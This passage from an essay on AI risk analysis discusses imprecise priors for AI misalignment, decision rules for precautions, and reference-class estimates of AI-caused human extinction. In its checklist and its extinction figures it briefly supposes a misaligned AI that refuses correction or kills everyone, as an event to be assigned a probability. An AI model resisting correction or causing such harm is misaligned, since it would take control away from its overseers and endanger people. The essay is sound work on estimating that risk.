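If Norton is right, nobody can derive either a 99 per cent probability of misalignment or a low one from complete ignorance. But his representation of ignorance is little help in making a decision, because it doesn't let us calculate an expected loss. He acknowledges that it doesn't follow the usual rules for adding probabilities or for Bayesian updating. He also doubts that sets of priors can represent ignorance, because every function in the set is still additive, and he thinks ignorance isn't.

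We are rarely as ignorant as his argument requires. Filomeno, in *Are non-accidental regularities a cosmic coincidence?*, distinguishes total ignorance from cases where we know the full space of possibilities. For laws of nature, he thinks knowing the space helps to justify spreading probability evenly. We don't know the full space of goals a future AI could have, but we aren't totally ignorant about its goals either, because we know something about how developers will train it.

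### Choosing an action

Someone with an imprecise prior still has to act. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and that a precaution would certainly prevent it but cause a loss of 1 unit. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 100p, where p is the probability of the catastrophe, so the precaution is worth taking if p is above 0.01.

If p ranges from 0.02 to 0.9, the expected loss without the precaution is between 2 and 90 units, and the precaution is worth taking for every p in that range. If p ranges from 0.001 to 0.5, the expected loss is between 0.1 and 50 units, so whether the precaution is worth taking depends on p, and different decision rules give different answers.

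| Rule | p from 0.02 to 0.9 | p from 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if every prior in the set favours it | Take the precaution | Don't take it |
| Permit any choice that some prior favours | Take the precaution | Either choice is permissible |
| Make the worst expected result as good as possible | Take the precaution | Take the precaution |

The first range is wider than the second, but it settles the choice because all of it is above 0.01. So an imprecise prior doesn't always leave people unable to decide. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 forum post about Elga's paper, uses his argument to dismiss the worry that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another. We don't need exact probabilities to answer that worry when every prior in the set favours the same action.

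The result of the unanimity rule depends on which option counts as acting. If the precaution is already in place and somebody proposes to drop it, the priors from 0.001 to 0.5 don't unanimously support dropping it. A company that treats releasing a model as the default and a regulator that treats waiting as the default could therefore apply the same rule to the same priors and still disagree.

The permissive rule leaves the choice open, so people can decide on other grounds, such as which mistake would be easier to reverse. Isaac Levi's version adds conditions of this kind, based on a person's values.

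Guarding against the worst expected result gives a definite answer, but that answer can depend entirely on the most pessimistic prior in the set. If p ranges from one in a million to 0.011, the rule still favours the precaution, because the worst expected loss without it is 1.1 units. The rule doesn't always favour caution about AI. If the precaution is a long delay, which might prevent AI from curing diseases, the expected loss from the delay might be anywhere from 1 to 60 units. With p from 0.001 to 0.5, the worst expected loss is then 60 units with the delay and 50 without it, so the rule favours going ahead.

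This rule also provides a reply to Elga. Someone whose probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 will refuse both bets if they consider each separately, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in the range. But if they look ahead, they will see that after accepting bet A, it is worth accepting bet B, since this replaces a possible expected loss of $5 with a certain gain of $5. If they refuse bet A, they will also refuse bet B and get nothing. So they accept both bets, without needing a plan that goes against their preferences.

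Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, points out that some rules for imprecise priors forbid refusing both bets, as Elga has acknowledged. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes another rule that forbids this, but then constructs a harder puzzle for people with imprecise priors. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. They think a rule that permits refusing both bets can still be reasonable, and warn that the kind of rule Chandler recommends gives odd advice in other cases.

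Elga hasn't shown that imprecise priors are irrational, but his argument makes it hard to defend one without saying how to act on it. Two people who report the same range may make opposite choices, so a report meant to guide a decision should state the decision rule as well as the range.

### Priors from reference classes

We could try to avoid choosing a measure over designs by looking at how often similar events have happened. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects many such comparisons, including newly intelligent species, earlier inventions, known threats to human survival and defective products. They give a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI will cause human extinction by 2070, depending on how one interprets and combines them. This range includes 0.01, so it wouldn't settle whether to take the precaution in our example.

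The comparison with intelligent species shows why the range is so wide. About half of megafauna species (very large animals) went extinct after humans arrived, which suggests a figure of 50 per cent if humans are the only relevant case. But other apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none has caused an extinction.

| Species that count as relevantly intelligent | Average share of megafauna species lost |
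|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| The 8 great ape species | 6.25% |
| About 450 primate species | 0.11% |

Every row uses the same extinctions but averages them over a different group. Averaging over species treats each species as an equally good model for AI. If we count genera (groups of related species) instead, the share of megafauna lost is 67 per cent. Dividing this by four, the number of great ape genera, gives about 17 per cent, nearly three times the figure for species.

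After choosing a reference class, someone still has to combine the estimates within it. For extinctions over fifty years caused by a newly intelligent species, Freitas-Groff gets 6.7 per cent from a weighted arithmetic mean and 0.5 per cent from a weighted geometric mean. The precaution would be worth taking at 6.7 per cent but not at 0.5 per cent.

Using the record of earlier inventions to estimate the risk from AI also requires a prior, because none of them has caused human extinction. Suppose there have been ten inventions as threatening as AI. The prior Freitas-Groff uses would give the next one a 4.5 per cent chance of causing extinction, while a uniform prior over possible failure rates would give 8.3 per cent. The estimate also depends on which inventions we judge threatening enough to count.

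Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", since each side can keep proposing classes that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones lead to high or low figures. This is a fair defence of reference classes as a starting point. It is easier to argue about whether AI is more like a new species or a new invention than about the size of a region in an abstract space of goals, so reference classes help show what people disagree about. But the argument is still about which possibilities to treat as equally likely.

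### A checklist for a stated prior

Someone might claim that a superintelligent AI has a 99 per cent chance of being misaligned because only 1 per cent of possible goals are acceptable. Readers can ask seven questions about this claim, one for each of the choices that go into a prior. The same questions apply equally to a very low estimate.

1. **Event.** What would have to happen for the claim to be true? Ask whether "misaligned" means having imperfect values, refusing correction or killing everyone, and by what date.
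2. **Variable.** Why count goals, and what would the answer be for behaviours, weights or training procedures?
3. **Limits.** Which goals are in the space, and who decided where it ends? If doubling its size would change the answer, the person needs a reason for the limit.
4. **Weighting.** Does every goal count equally? If simpler goals count for more, ask which language determines what is simple, and check that the argument doesn't count the same advantage twice.
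5. **Robustness.** What are the highest and lowest figures that other reasonable measures give?
6. **Evidence from training.** Does the 99 per cent already take into account how developers train AI? If it doesn't, evidence that is ten times more likely for an aligned system would reduce it to about 91 per cent. If it does, using that evidence again would count it twice.
7. **Width of the answer.** How far could the figure move without conflicting with the evidence? Compare the whole range with the probability at which the decision would change. If the precaution pays above 0.01, it makes no difference whether the range is 0.3 to 0.99 or 0.6 to 0.7, but a range of 0.005 to 0.02 leaves the choice open.
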